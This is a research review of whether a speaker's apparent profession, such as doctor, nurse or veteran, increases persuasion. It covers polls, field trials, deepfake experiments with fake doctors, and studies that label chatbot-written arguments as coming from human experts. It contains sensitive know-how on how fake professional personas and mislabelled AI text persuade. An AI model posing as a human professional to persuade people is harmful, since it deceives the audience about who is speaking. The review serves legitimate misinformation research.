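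Trust in veterans has held up better. *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese, 2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in veterans, nine points more than in the military. When Gallup last asked about military officers, in December 2024, 59 percent rated their ethics highly, down from 71 percent in 2017 (Gallup, 2024). Soldiers have less of an advantage outside the United States. Across 32 countries, Ipsos (2024) found that 43 percent of people considered members of the armed forces trustworthy, only five points more than said the same of ordinary people, while doctors led ordinary people by 20 points.

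| Group | What respondents were choosing | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | "High" or "very high" ethics | 67% | Gallup, US, December 2025 |
| Veterans | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | 70% | Maese, US, June 2026 |
| Military officers | "High" or "very high" ethics | 59% | Gallup, US, December 2024 |
| The military | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | 61% | Maese, US, June 2026 |
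| The military | "A great deal" of confidence only | 41% | Seck, US, November 2026 |
| Members of the armed forces | "Trustworthy" | 43% | Ipsos, 32 countries, mid-2024 |

The 61 and 41 percent for the military are compatible, since the first figure counts two favourable answers and the second only the warmest.

Republicans and Democrats differ much more in their confidence in the military than in their confidence in veterans. Republicans were 46 points more confident than Democrats in the military in June 2026, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. For veterans the gap was 23 points, with 84 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats expressing high confidence. A fake veteran might therefore persuade Democrats more easily than a fake serving soldier who poses with the president, as Jessica Foster did. High confidence in veterans was also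 more common among people aged 55 and over (79 percent) than among those under 35 (57 percent).

Ipsos' *Professions Americans do and don't trust* (September 2026) found that teachers, doctors, scientists and soldiers were the only occupations that most Americans trusted. Nurses may be missing only because the poll didn't ask about them. Pollsters choose which occupations to list, and the British index, for example, leaves out the military.

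### Why a trust rating doesn't measure persuasion

A trust survey measures how people feel about an occupation when a pollster asks about it. It can't measure a persuasion effect because it has no message and no control group.

The rating also measures how many people trust a profession, not how strongly they trust it. If everybody trusted doctors just enough to say yes, the result would be 100 percent, even though a doctor's word might persuade almost no one. Credibility also depends on expertise as well as honesty. Engineers score 90 percent in the British survey, above doctors, but few people would ask an engineer for medical advice.

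By Bayes' rule, trust in a speaker makes a message more persuasive only when the audience doesn't already know the speaker's position. For example, people who trust doctors completely, and have known for years that doctors advise against smoking, learn nothing when another doctor repeats the advice.

Asking people whether a profession would sway them doesn't reliably show whether it would. In a 2025 survey that Maese cites, 55 percent of Americans said they would be more inclined to back a candidate with military experience, and 7 percent said they would be less inclined to. But the question mentioned only that one attractive quality. Voters in a real election also see a party label, and many would never vote for a veteran from the other party.

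Among the Americans surveyed in 2023, 86 percent of those with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals had had a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 68 percent of the rest. After adjusting for age, education, income and similar factors, Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of vaccination were 4.9 times as high among people with a lot of trust as among people with none. The ratio fell to 1.9 when they also adjusted for trust in scientists and in people generally, so a good part of the link between trust and vaccination reflects a broader tendency to trust.

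Refusing a vaccine could also reduce trust, if people come to resent the doctors who recommend it. To check this, the team followed unvaccinated people from one survey to the next. At every point the researchers examined, those with high trust in physicians and hospitals were more likely to get vaccinated by the next survey. That makes the reverse explanation less likely, but a third factor, such as the views of friends and family, could still produce both the trust and the vaccination. The team notes that its design can't establish causation. It also cites a meta-analysis of 47 earlier studies, in which trust in physicians was associated with better self-reported health but not with better health on objective measures.

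### Doctors and nurses as messengers

In the largest experiment with real health professionals, doctors and nurses recorded short videos urging people to stay at home. The videos ran as Facebook ads and reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving 2020 and 23 million before Christmas (Emily Breza, Fatima Cody Stanford, Marcella Alsan and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*).

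The researchers randomly assigned roughly 800 US counties to a high-intensity or a low-intensity group. They then showed the ads in randomly chosen postal areas, covering three-quarters of those in high-intensity counties and one-quarter of those in low-intensity counties. This let them compare travel in the two groups of counties, and infections in postal areas with and without the ads.

In the three days before the holidays, people in high-intensity counties cut the distance they travelled by about one percentage point more than people in low-intensity counties (95 percent interval 0.4 to 1.6). The share of people who left home on the holiday didn't change detectably. In the two weeks starting five days after the holiday, infections were 3.5 percent lower (0.7 to 6.2) in postal areas that received the ads than in areas that didn't.

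The inexpensive campaign had real effects, and location data and official case counts are better evidence of them than a questionnaire. But the trial compared heavier and lighter doses of the same campaign. It did not test the same appeal from a plumber or an actor, so the timely reminder may have mattered as much as the speakers' professions. The ads also combined doctors and nurses, so their separate effects are unknown.

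In a later campaign, trusted messengers did little to persuade a stubborn audience. Lisa Ho, Emily Breza, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Large-Scale Social Media Advertising Campaigns on COVID-19 Vaccination*, tested videos by doctors and nurses around the peak of the Omicron wave, when people who were still unvaccinated had already had a year to hear doctors' views. The videos reached 17.8 million Facebook users in the United States and 11.5 million in France. Vaccinations did not rise detectably in either country, and the American results ruled out an increase in first doses of more than about 0.16 percentage points.

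Knowledge is easier to change. In *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, Carlos Torres, Lucy Ogbu-Nwobodo, Marcella Alsan and colleagues (2021) showed 20,460 Black and white American adults without a college degree either videos of physicians explaining how to prevent COVID-19 or videos on other subjects. Those who watched the physicians then had about 11 percent fewer gaps in their knowledge of the disease. The team also varied the physician's race and whether the physician acknowledged racial injustice, but neither clearly changed the results.

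That control group accounts for the time spent watching videos, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the speakers' profession. People who watched the physicians received facts about COVID-19 that the others didn't, and a well-briefed teacher might have taught them as much.

In the Czech Republic, the economists Vojtěch Bartoš, Michal Bauer, Jana Cahlíková and Julie Chytilová tested the influence of medical opinion without showing people a doctor on screen (*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). They surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90 percent trusted the vaccines. When 2,101 members of the public guessed that share, the most common answer was 50 percent. The economists told some of these people, chosen at random, the true figure and followed everyone for nine months. Vaccination was about four or five percentage points higher among those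 told the figure.

The gain in the Czech trial lasted, whereas the advantage of credible sources in laboratory studies tends to shrink within weeks. One likely reason is that the message was the doctors' own opinion, so people couldn't remember it and forget who it came from. The trial also suggests why later video campaigns struggled, since its single sentence taught Czechs something they hadn't known about doctors.

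Even this experiment didn't isolate the effect of occupation, because no participants heard that 90 percent of engineers or neighbours trusted the vaccines. A large majority of any group might have had some influence. Still, if people can misjudge doctors' views so badly, a few dozen invented doctors on social media might strengthen the impression that the profession is deeply divided, even if no single one persuades many viewers.

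Ahmad Abu-Akel, Andreas Spitz and Robert West (2021) asked 12,194 people in six countries whether they would share a call for social distancing, keeping the words the same but changing the speaker. In *Effect of spokesperson attribution on public health message sharing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, they report that people were most willing when the call came from Anthony Fauci, the American immunologist, less willing when it came from a government spokesperson, and least willing when it came from celebrities.

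Only the name changed, so the difference must be due to the speaker. But Fauci was by then one of the most famous doctors in the world, so his result reflects both his personal reputation and his profession. It is better evidence of what someone might gain by cloning Fauci than of what they might gain by inventing a doctor. The celebrities may also have done worse than an unknown person would have.

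The study closest to this question is Marcella Alsan and Sarah Eichmeyer's *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (2024). They showed Black and white American men without a college education videos about flu vaccination, varying the message and whether the speaker appeared as a medical expert or a layperson. Laypeople of the same race as the viewer increased demand for the vaccine most, especially among the men who had been least willing to get it.

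Alsan and Eichmeyer see a trade-off. Experts have better qualifications, but they are socially distant from poorer and less educated people. A layperson who resembles the viewer lacks the qualifications but benefits from being socially closer. This suggests that a white coat doesn't always help, even on a medical subject, where it should help most.

This result may not apply to every fake doctor. Most adults already know that doctors recommend flu vaccination, so the title added less than it would for an obscure supplement. The participants were also all men with little education, who may have had particular reasons to be wary of medicine. Still, the experiment shows that a profession can make a speaker seem socially distant as well as expert, and a trust survey would not detect the persuasion lost to that distance.

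### Officers and veterans as messengers

Most experiments on military sources test endorsements. Respondents read that officers or veterans support a policy or candidate, usually without any argument from them. These experiments show the effect of the source more clearly than health campaigns do, but they measure only what people say in surveys.

In a survey experiment for *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp (2018) asked more than 5,500 people about sending American forces abroad. Some participants read that senior military leaders supported or opposed the intervention. Reading that the leaders supported it raised approval by about three percentage points, while reading that they opposed it lowered approval by about seven.

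The asymmetry may arise because people expect generals to favour military action, and so learn more from a general's objection than from a general's agreement. Another possible explanation is that people tend to give bad news more weight. The experiment concerned senior leaders on the subject they know best, and did not establish that a sergeant or a veteran would have the same influence, or that military leaders move opinion more than equally senior diplomats would.

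The same three researchers had already studied elections in *Military Campaigns*, a 2012 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They told some voters that most members of the military and veterans backed one of the presidential candidates. This helped Barack Obama among some independents but did little for Mitt Romney. Voters probably already assumed that the military leaned Republican, so only support for the Democrat would have surprised them.

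The study compared voters who learned of an endorsement with voters who didn't. It shows that military support can matter to some people, but not that it matters more than support from nurses, farmers or any other respected group. Because the endorsement named both veterans and serving personnel, the study can't separate their effects.

Candidates can also use their own military service to appeal to voters. Monika McDermott and Costas Panagopoulos (2015), in *Be All That You Can Be*, tested service as an "information cue", a fact from which voters infer a candidate's other qualities. It mainly helped Democratic candidates. Republicans, whose party already had a reputation for being strong on defence, had less to gain.

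Varying one line of a biography isolates the effect of occupation well, but the outcome measured was support for the candidate. Voters may admire a veteran without believing what the veteran says about prices or vaccines. Someone running a fake persona can gain followers through admiration alone, but to spread a false claim they also need people to believe what the persona says.

### Veterans outside military subjects

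The medical and military studies have opposite weaknesses. The Facebook and Czech trials measured what people did, but couldn't separate the effect of the profession from that of the message or of a large majority. The military studies better isolated the effect of the source, but mostly measured opinions. Their effects of three to seven points look larger than the one-point change in travel, but changing a survey answer is much easier than cancelling a Thanksgiving trip.

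In *Armies and Influence*, Tyler Jost and Joshua Kertzer (2024) found that Americans deferred more to officials and advisers with military experience, even on non-military issues. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a person's profile at once to measure how much each one matters. In a second experiment, people also valued military experience when choosing who should fill senior posts.

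This is the best evidence that military prestige carries over to subjects outside the military, and it counts against the prediction that a uniform helps only when the speaker has relevant knowledge. But the issues belonged to foreign policy, where a former officer might plausibly know something useful, and the people in the profiles were members of a policy elite. The finding may not apply to someone like a retired corporal recommending vitamins.

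Shared identity could also explain veterans' appeal, since audiences may associate veterans and soldiers with their own patriotism, region, class or party. The polls are consistent with this. Republicans and older people have the most confidence in veterans, and Americans in rural areas and small towns are more likely than city dwellers to trust elected officials with military experience (85 versus 71 percent in Maese's report). The vaccine experiment with laypeople showed that a familiar kind of person can be effective even without expertise.

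If veterans persuade mainly as members of the audience's own group, they should do best among Republicans and with messages Republicans already like. If they persuade because their support carries information, they should do best when they say something unexpected. The election studies fit the second explanation better, because Democrats were the ones who gained from a military connection. But elections involve a fixed choice between two parties. On social media, people follow accounts they enjoy and skip the rest, so group identity may matter more there.

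Researchers could separate the two by having a veteran and a civilian with the same accent, home town and apparent politics read the same script about a health product to viewers of both parties. If the veteran were still more persuasive, military service would explain the difference. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

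## Experiments with synthetic speakers who are given a profession

Synthetic speakers should make it easier to test the effect of a profession, because a researcher can show the same generated presenter in a white coat in one version and a jumper in another, avoiding differences between actors' performances. Few researchers have done this. In the experiment closest to this design, a fake doctor was far more convincing than a fake socialite with a criminal record, but in another, fake scientists did no better than fake influencers. Neither experiment included an unknown speaker with no stated occupation.

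### How persuasive fake video is without a profession

A video of a fake doctor might persuade people because the speaker appears to be a doctor or because the message is on video. Most of the evidence on the effect of video alone comes from politics. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger made new political deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners, and viewers found them about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. More than 40 percent of a representative sample of Americans believed scandals that had never happened, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, but headlines and sound recordings were just as convincing. The deepfakes also lowered people's opinion of the politician about as much as other fake news did.

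Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2021) compared genuine political clips with transcripts in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*. People were more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched it than if they read the transcript, but video was only slightly better at changing their attitudes.

Realistic video may help a fake doctor less than it helps a fake scandal, and the doctor's apparent expertise may matter more. Real footage of a politician taking a bribe proves that the politician is guilty, but real footage of a doctor recommending a probiotic proves only that the doctor recommended it. Viewers must still decide whether the doctor is right.

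PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations, even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Most of the harm had disappeared within a week.

### A fictitious doctor from the World Health Organization

Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, found some advantage for video with a medical message. They showed each of 308 American Facebook users one of three posts. One contained a 38-second deepfake claiming that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer, another made the same claim in text, and the third was a genuine video about a meteor shower. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with three statements about the supposed dangers of cold water.

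Average agreement was 3.10 after the deepfake, 2.63 after the text and 2.41 after the meteor video. The difference between the deepfake and the text equals about eight points on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, even the people who watched the deepfake disagreed with the claim.

The video's lead over the text also depends on a statistical adjustment. Lee and Hameleers had asked participants beforehand about related beliefs, such as whether clean eating can treat cancer. When they adjusted the results for the answers, the *p*-value was .048, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time if video and text worked equally well. Without the adjustment it was .122, which researchers would not normally consider statistically significant.

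Adjusting for earlier beliefs is a legitimate way to reduce random variation, and here those beliefs were closely related to the later answers (a correlation of 0.56). But each group had only about 100 people, so a result that depends on the adjustment needs repeating. The deepfake's lead over the meteor video is more reliable because it was statistically significant with or without the adjustment.

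Both versions of the claim used an invented doctor, "Dr. Sarah Jones" of the World Health Organization (WHO). The text quoted her, and the video showed her being interviewed. Her face belonged to a real doctor. Lee and Hameleers took it from a medical video on YouTube and placed it over the face of a research assistant. Most viewers would have had no way to tell Jones from a clone.

Jones had the same title in both versions, so the experiment can't show how much the title added. It can't have added much in the text version, because the researchers detected no more belief in the WHO doctor's claim among people who read it than among people who had watched the meteors. The claim may have been too implausible for any title to make it convincing.

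The video displayed the profession more prominently, with a white coat and a photograph of Jones beside her affiliation. Sungkyunkwan University's *The vivid realism of AI deepfakes undermines our judgement* attributes the result partly to this imitation of medical authority. That may be right, but a moving face and a human voice could produce the same result without any medical authority. The experiment did not include the same video with a speaker in ordinary clothes and no title, which would help separate the two explanations.

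People who described themselves as careful about health information were, if anything, more vulnerable to the deepfake. Among participants well above average on this measure, agreement was about 3.4 after the deepfake and 2.5 after the text, compared with 2.8 and 2.7 among those well below average. This fits Kruglanski and Thompson's argument that attentive people also use a speaker's credentials as evidence. But people who call themselves careful may not be, and those who watched closely may have been persuaded more by the false explanation than by the doctor.

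### A family doctor and a fraudster

The closest experiment, by Spearing and colleagues, used a deepfake witness to a hit-and-run. A voiceover introduced her as either a GP (family doctor) or a socialite with fraud convictions. In the clip, just under a minute long and supposedly from a local podcast, she says she recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a fictional politician. The team made her with Synthesia, a commercial video generator, using footage of a real actress.

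The voiceover, also AI-generated, was about 100 words long. In it, the GP was named Dr Anjali Patel and the socialite was named Anjalikumaraswamy Srinivasan. Half the viewers of each version had seen a warning that the video had "been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to be false. Everyone then rated Whittaker's guilt from −3 to +3, with zero labelled "impossible to say".

The GP's overall advantage was about 0.68 (*d*), but it was about 0.9 among viewers who didn't see the warning and about 0.45 among those who did. These figures can be calculated from the reported *F*-values, which compare the differences between groups with the random variation within them. For two equal groups with *N* people in total, *d* = 2√(*F*/*N*). The overall 0.68 comes from an *F* of 113.68 and the 996 people who saw a video. The interaction between introduction and warning had an *F* of 12.98,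 so the GP's advantage was larger without the warning than with it by 4√(12.98/996), or about 0.46. Half of that, 0.23, is added to the overall figure for viewers who didn't see the warning and subtracted for those who did. The same method works for the other ratings.

| GP's advantage over the socialite (*d*) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in Whittaker's guilt | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| How reliable the video seemed | 0.78 | 0.24 |
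| How fake the video seemed | about 0 | about 0 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, the average unwarned viewer who heard about the GP would be more convinced of Whittaker's guilt than about 82 percent of those who heard about the socialite. With the warning, the figure would be about 67 percent.

Viewers gave the accusation more weight when it came from the GP, but the introduction made no detectable difference to whether they thought the video was a deepfake (*p* = .793). Her title therefore didn't work by making the fake look more genuine.

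The warning lowered belief in Whittaker's guilt by about 0.73 when the witness was a GP and 0.27 when she was a socialite. This agrees with the prediction that suspicion should reduce a fake professional's persuasiveness more than another fake speaker's. The warning also made viewers doubt the introduction. Those who had seen the warning rated the voiceover praising the GP as less reliable than the one discrediting the socialite.

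Together, the warning and the information about the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect that the GP video had without a warning. People who received both still thought Whittaker guiltier than people who saw no video did.

Some of the GP's advantage may have been reasonable. Viewers were warned only that the content was "likely" to be false, so they could allow some chance that the footage was real, and a real GP's word would deserve more weight than a convicted fraudster's. The experiment does not show that the advantage persists when viewers are certain that the doctor does not exist.

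It is unclear how much of the 0.90 is due to the profession, because nobody heard a neutral introduction. Medical training doesn't help anyone recognise a driver, so the GP's title could only have helped by making her seem more honest or responsible. A title might add more when a doctor talks about medicine, where expertise matters too.

The names were also different. Patel is a familiar surname in Britain, whereas "Anjalikumaraswamy Srinivasan" is long and may have been hard for many participants to follow. The credentials also came from a narrator, whose voiceover Spearing and colleagues designed to resemble a journalist's commentary on a video already in circulation, rather than a deceiver's attempt to build up the speaker. Viewers may give less weight to credentials that a fake doctor claims for herself.

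In the team's first experiment, British participants believed the witness more when she had an Indian accent than a British one, and they were less likely to think that version was a deepfake. Spearing and colleagues suspect that flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to notice in a familiar accent. Among people who saw no warning, those who thought the British-accented video more fake also tended to think Whittaker less guilty (a correlation of −0.24), but the link was not clear for the Indian accent. Changing the accent may therefore have changed how artificial the speaker seemed as well as who she seemed to be. A white coat could cause the same problem if the software draws it badly.

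### Scientists and influencers

*AI Can Correct but Not Convince* reports the only one of these experiments that varied both the speaker's occupation and whether the speaker was human. The 996 participants watched a video of health misinformation, and all but a control group then saw one of sixteen TikTok-style videos debunking it. The presenter was a scientist or an influencer, was human or AI-generated, and spoke neutrally or emotionally.

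The debunking videos reduced belief in the misinformation by about 25 percent, and the human and AI presenters did equally well. Whether the presenter was a scientist or an influencer made no difference to belief, to ratings of the presenter's credibility and trustworthiness, or to people's willingness to share the video.

This result is the best evidence against a general advantage for synthetic professionals. It is surprising because few people say in polls that they trust influencers. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ, which suggests that viewers either hardly noticed the speaker's occupation or saw an influencer who debunks myths as an expert anyway.

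The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Even if nearly all 996 people had seen a debunking video, the 95 percent interval for a simple comparison of scientists with influencers would extend about 0.12 (*d*) on either side of the estimate. The interval for the interaction, which shows whether occupation matters more for AI presenters than for human ones, would extend about 0.25 on either side. An advantage as large as the GP's over the socialite is very unlikely, but the results don't rule out a modest advantage for scientists or a modest difference between real and synthetic scientists.

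The effect of a speaker's title may also depend on the content of the video. A debunking video can explain why a claim is wrong, so the title adds less. Someone selling a useless supplement has no good explanation to offer and may rely more on looking like a doctor. People are also more used to asking doctors than scientists for advice about their own health.

### A presenter who looks like the viewer

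Other features of a synthetic speaker can change belief while the script stays the same. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 434 women from literacy centres in poor urban areas of India. The researchers generated two versions of a twelve-minute Hindi video about ten common myths, such as that vaccines cause infertility. The presenter looked like a woman from the viewers' own community in one version and like a Western woman in the other. Some participants saw no video.

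Rani and colleagues scored the women's beliefs from −1 to +1, where +1 meant rejecting the misinformation completely. Scores rose by 0.12 with the local-looking presenter and 0.06 with the Western-looking one, equivalent to six and three points on a 0–100 scale. Adjusted for earlier beliefs, the difference between the presenters was *d* = 0.31, and it had not shrunk three weeks later. But it appeared only for claims that the researchers had asked about before the video, not for those they first raised afterwards.

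The local-looking presenter had the largest advantage on beliefs that the community reinforces, such as blaming women for infertility, and almost none where the women just lacked medical knowledge, such as how vaccines work. Alsan and Eichmeyer likewise found in a vaccine experiment with real speakers that resembling the audience can help a messenger.

Rani and colleagues did not vary the presenter's profession, but their results suggest that a medical title should help most when people lack a fact that a doctor would know, which is where resemblance helped least. A synthetic doctor who also looks local might benefit from both the title and the resemblance. But the study had no truly neutral presenter, and viewers may have seen the Western-looking woman as an outsider. The difference between her and the local-looking presenter could therefore come from her disadvantage as much as from the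 other's appeal.

### Seeming credible and changing beliefs

Much of the research on AI-generated doctors measures only whether they seem credible. In *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 294 people in the Chinese city of Changsha rated the credibility of AI-generated pictures of doctors aged 25, 40 and 60. Another 300 rated pictures of real people of the same ages. The scale ran from 3 to 15.

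| Median credibility | Age 25 | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated doctor | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Human doctor | 11 | 12 | 14 |

People seem to apply their assumptions about older doctors to older-looking AI doctors. Liu and colleagues ran two separate surveys without randomly dividing people between them, and the people in the second survey used social media more heavily, so the similar scores don't prove that AI doctors are as credible as human ones. Malkoç cites the study as experimental evidence that people trust older-looking AI doctors more, but participants rated only doctors, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone believed a health claim.

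Zhang (2026), in *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, compared real doctors on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with AI presenters that delivered the same content. In a survey, 101 people aged 60 or over rated how much such videos had improved their health knowledge. Doctors averaged 4.33 out of 5 and AI presenters 4.07. For attitudes towards a healthy lifestyle, the averages were 4.25 and 4.05.

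These figures measure what people thought they had gained from videos they had already seen, not what they had learned. Zhang also ran an experiment, but it had only 18 participants, and both groups that watched videos saw the doctors as well as the AI presenters. The doctors had over a million followers each, while the AI presenters had no medical credentials, and the software could not give them a doctor's coat. Any preference for the doctors could therefore be due to their profession, their fame or their being human.

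In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) showed 536 people in China an openly AI-generated presenter giving advice about sleep. One version of the presenter looked more realistic, gestured more and spoke more personally. This version gave viewers a stronger sense that someone was present, but it had no detectable direct effect on their trust in the information.

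Viewers who felt that presence more strongly also tended to find the source more credible and the advice more trustworthy. Huo and colleagues measured these judgments at the same time, so they can't tell which led to which. They also cite a cancer-screening study, *The detachment of responsibility* (Wang, Wu and Ni, 2026), as evidence that AI speakers can persuade less than human professionals when it matters who is accountable for the advice.

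Credibility ratings are a poor substitute for measuring belief. The AI presenters in *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* seemed less credible and trustworthy than the human presenters but corrected false beliefs just as well. In three preregistered experiments, *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visible flaws in deepfakes made a message less credible but hardly affected what people learned from it. Weikmann and colleagues found that a deepfake of a politician could create a false belief even though viewers gave it low credibility ratings.

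People can be influenced by a speaker they know is fake. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment with deepfakes in which Donald Trump retracted misinformation about wind energy. The deepfakes reduced belief in the misinformation compared with a real video of him on another subject, although nearly 80 percent of participants recognised the fake.

One possible reason is that people judge the video and its message separately. They may dislike a stiff face or a synthetic voice and still remember an explanation that made sense. If so, viewers who call an AI doctor creepy or untrustworthy may still believe the advice. An older doctor could also get higher ratings without persuading more viewers.

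Credibility can also affect whether people share a video. People in the debunking experiment were less willing to share videos with AI presenters, so a fake doctor who persuades each viewer as well as a real one might still reach fewer people.

### Comparisons that are still missing

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how much people believe an AI-generated doctor and an AI-generated stranger of no stated occupation when both read the same script. The table shows how close existing studies come to this comparison and related ones.

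| Comparison needed | Closest experiment | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic doctor and synthetic stranger | Spearing and colleagues | A stranger without a bad reputation, and a medical claim |
| The same pair, when viewers know that both are fake | Spearing and colleagues, with the warning | The same, plus certainty that the video is fake |
| Effect of the profession for real and for synthetic speakers | *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* | A doctor, and a speaker with no stated occupation |
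| Cloned doctor and invented doctor | None | – |
| Synthetic nurse or soldier and synthetic stranger | None | – |

The gap in research on cloned doctors matters because fraudulent advertisements already use real doctors' faces and voices. Baydili and colleagues describe a study that used a physician's cloned voice to educate patients, but that study didn't test whether people believe or share deceptive recordings. They found little evidence linking medical deepfakes to lasting changes in behaviour or to patient harm.

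The best available evidence on soldiers still comes from survey experiments about real officers and veterans. Participants in those experiments read about military support or service rather than watching a person in uniform.

Experiments that keep the script the same may also underestimate how persuasive a fake doctor can be. Malkoç predicts that people will believe a false claim more readily in clinical language than in everyday language. A doctor can use clinical language without seeming odd, but a stranger might sound pretentious. To measure this advantage, researchers would need to test each speaker with both a technical script and a plain one.

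## Experiments that change the stated author of AI-written text

Researchers can change the stated author of a text by editing one line above it, so the results don't depend on how well a face or accent was faked. In some of these experiments, AI-written arguments were about equally persuasive whoever the stated author was. In others, people changed their minds more when they thought they were dealing with a person or an expert. Hardly any of the experiments compared text attributed to a doctor or nurse with text attributed to another person.

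That gap matters because readers can get two pieces of information from a *source label*, a statement about who or what produced a message. If a chatbot's answer is labelled "written by a nurse", readers will think that the author is human and that she is a nurse. Comparing a person with a machine gives the effect of *seeming human*, and comparing a nurse with some other person gives the effect of *seeming professional*. A fake nurse may benefit from both effects, while a fake shop assistant benefits only from seeming human.

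### An expert label on policy arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) provide the most precise evidence against a large effect in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write four messages of about 100 words, each arguing for a position on a little-discussed policy question, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, attributed to a "policy expert", an "expert AI model" or no one.

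Reading a message moved support for the policy position by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages labeled as written by a human expert produced 1.04 points more change than messages labeled as written by AI, which produced 0.11 points more than unlabeled messages. The human-expert label therefore added only about 1.2 points compared with no label. In the preprint of the same paper, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) report a 95 percent interval of −0.69 to 3.00 for that difference.

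Unlabelled messages moved support by 9.35 points, so naming a human expert increased their effect by about an eighth at the best estimate and about a third at the upper end of the interval. The experiment makes a very large advantage unlikely, at least for messages like these, but an advantage big enough to be useful to a political campaign or a supplement seller is still possible.

The messages already contained expert endorsement, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to include data from two expert sources and a quotation from an expert. The message about importing medicines quotes Janet Woodcock of the US drug regulator, and the one about geoengineering quotes the climate scientist Alan Robock. People in all three groups read these names, so naming an anonymous "policy expert" as the author at the top may have added little. By contrast, a fake doctor selling a probiotic may be the only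 authority in the video.

Participants also learned little about the author from the label. They picked a number from one to ten and then read the view of, for example, "policy expert" number seven, who had no name, employer or face. Few people have strong feelings about policy experts as an occupation, whereas most have met a nurse. Among readers who saw no label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

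Of five personal characteristics, only age clearly changed the result. Among older participants, messages labelled as AI-written moved support about three points less than messages labelled as human-written. Supplement sellers often want to reach older people, who may therefore respond more to a human-looking source than the average result suggests.

### Arguing with a supposed expert

A label might matter more in a conversation, where people spend several minutes talking with the supposed author. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that a chat with a language model could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked whether the effect depended on people knowing they were talking to a machine.

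In one experiment, researchers analysed 955 people who held either a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about ten points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and five for the other beliefs, and the label made no detectable difference to either drop.

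The word "expert" implied, but did not state, that the partner was human. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little for the researchers to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out when they had been promised an expert (47.5 percent, compared with 42.7 percent), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept the same opinion.

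Boissin and colleagues report a *Bayes factor* of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. The evidence about the label is weaker than this number suggests, because the model that predicted the data less well had six extra terms, for the label, a more human-like style of writing, and the ways these might combine with each other and with the type of belief. If each term contributed equally, the factor would be about nine per term, which is fair but far from overwhelming evidence against an effect of the label.

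*Artificial Influence?* (2025), by Natasha Goel and colleagues, reports a different result from a similar experiment on 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Each of them talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds, believing they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Participants in every group became less certain of their belief, and 29 percent of participants switched to the accurate one. The supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more than the supposed fellow respondent did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not.

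The expert and the fellow respondent both seemed human here, so the difference between them is much closer to an effect of seeming professional than anything in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues. The comparison is still imperfect, because the fellow respondent was introduced as disagreeing, which may have put people on their guard, and the expert had knowledge of the topic but no stated occupation. The result also doesn't establish that the expert persuaded more than ChatGPT, because ChatGPT may have fallen between the two.

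Goel (2025) concludes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that people still preferred a human expert, and warns that this preference could tempt people to label AI-written content as human-written. The conversations did not work on every belief, failing to shift two that are common among Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

### When the partner seems human

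*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot had a clear advantage when people thought it was human. The researchers recruited British and American people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed about the pandemic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire department.

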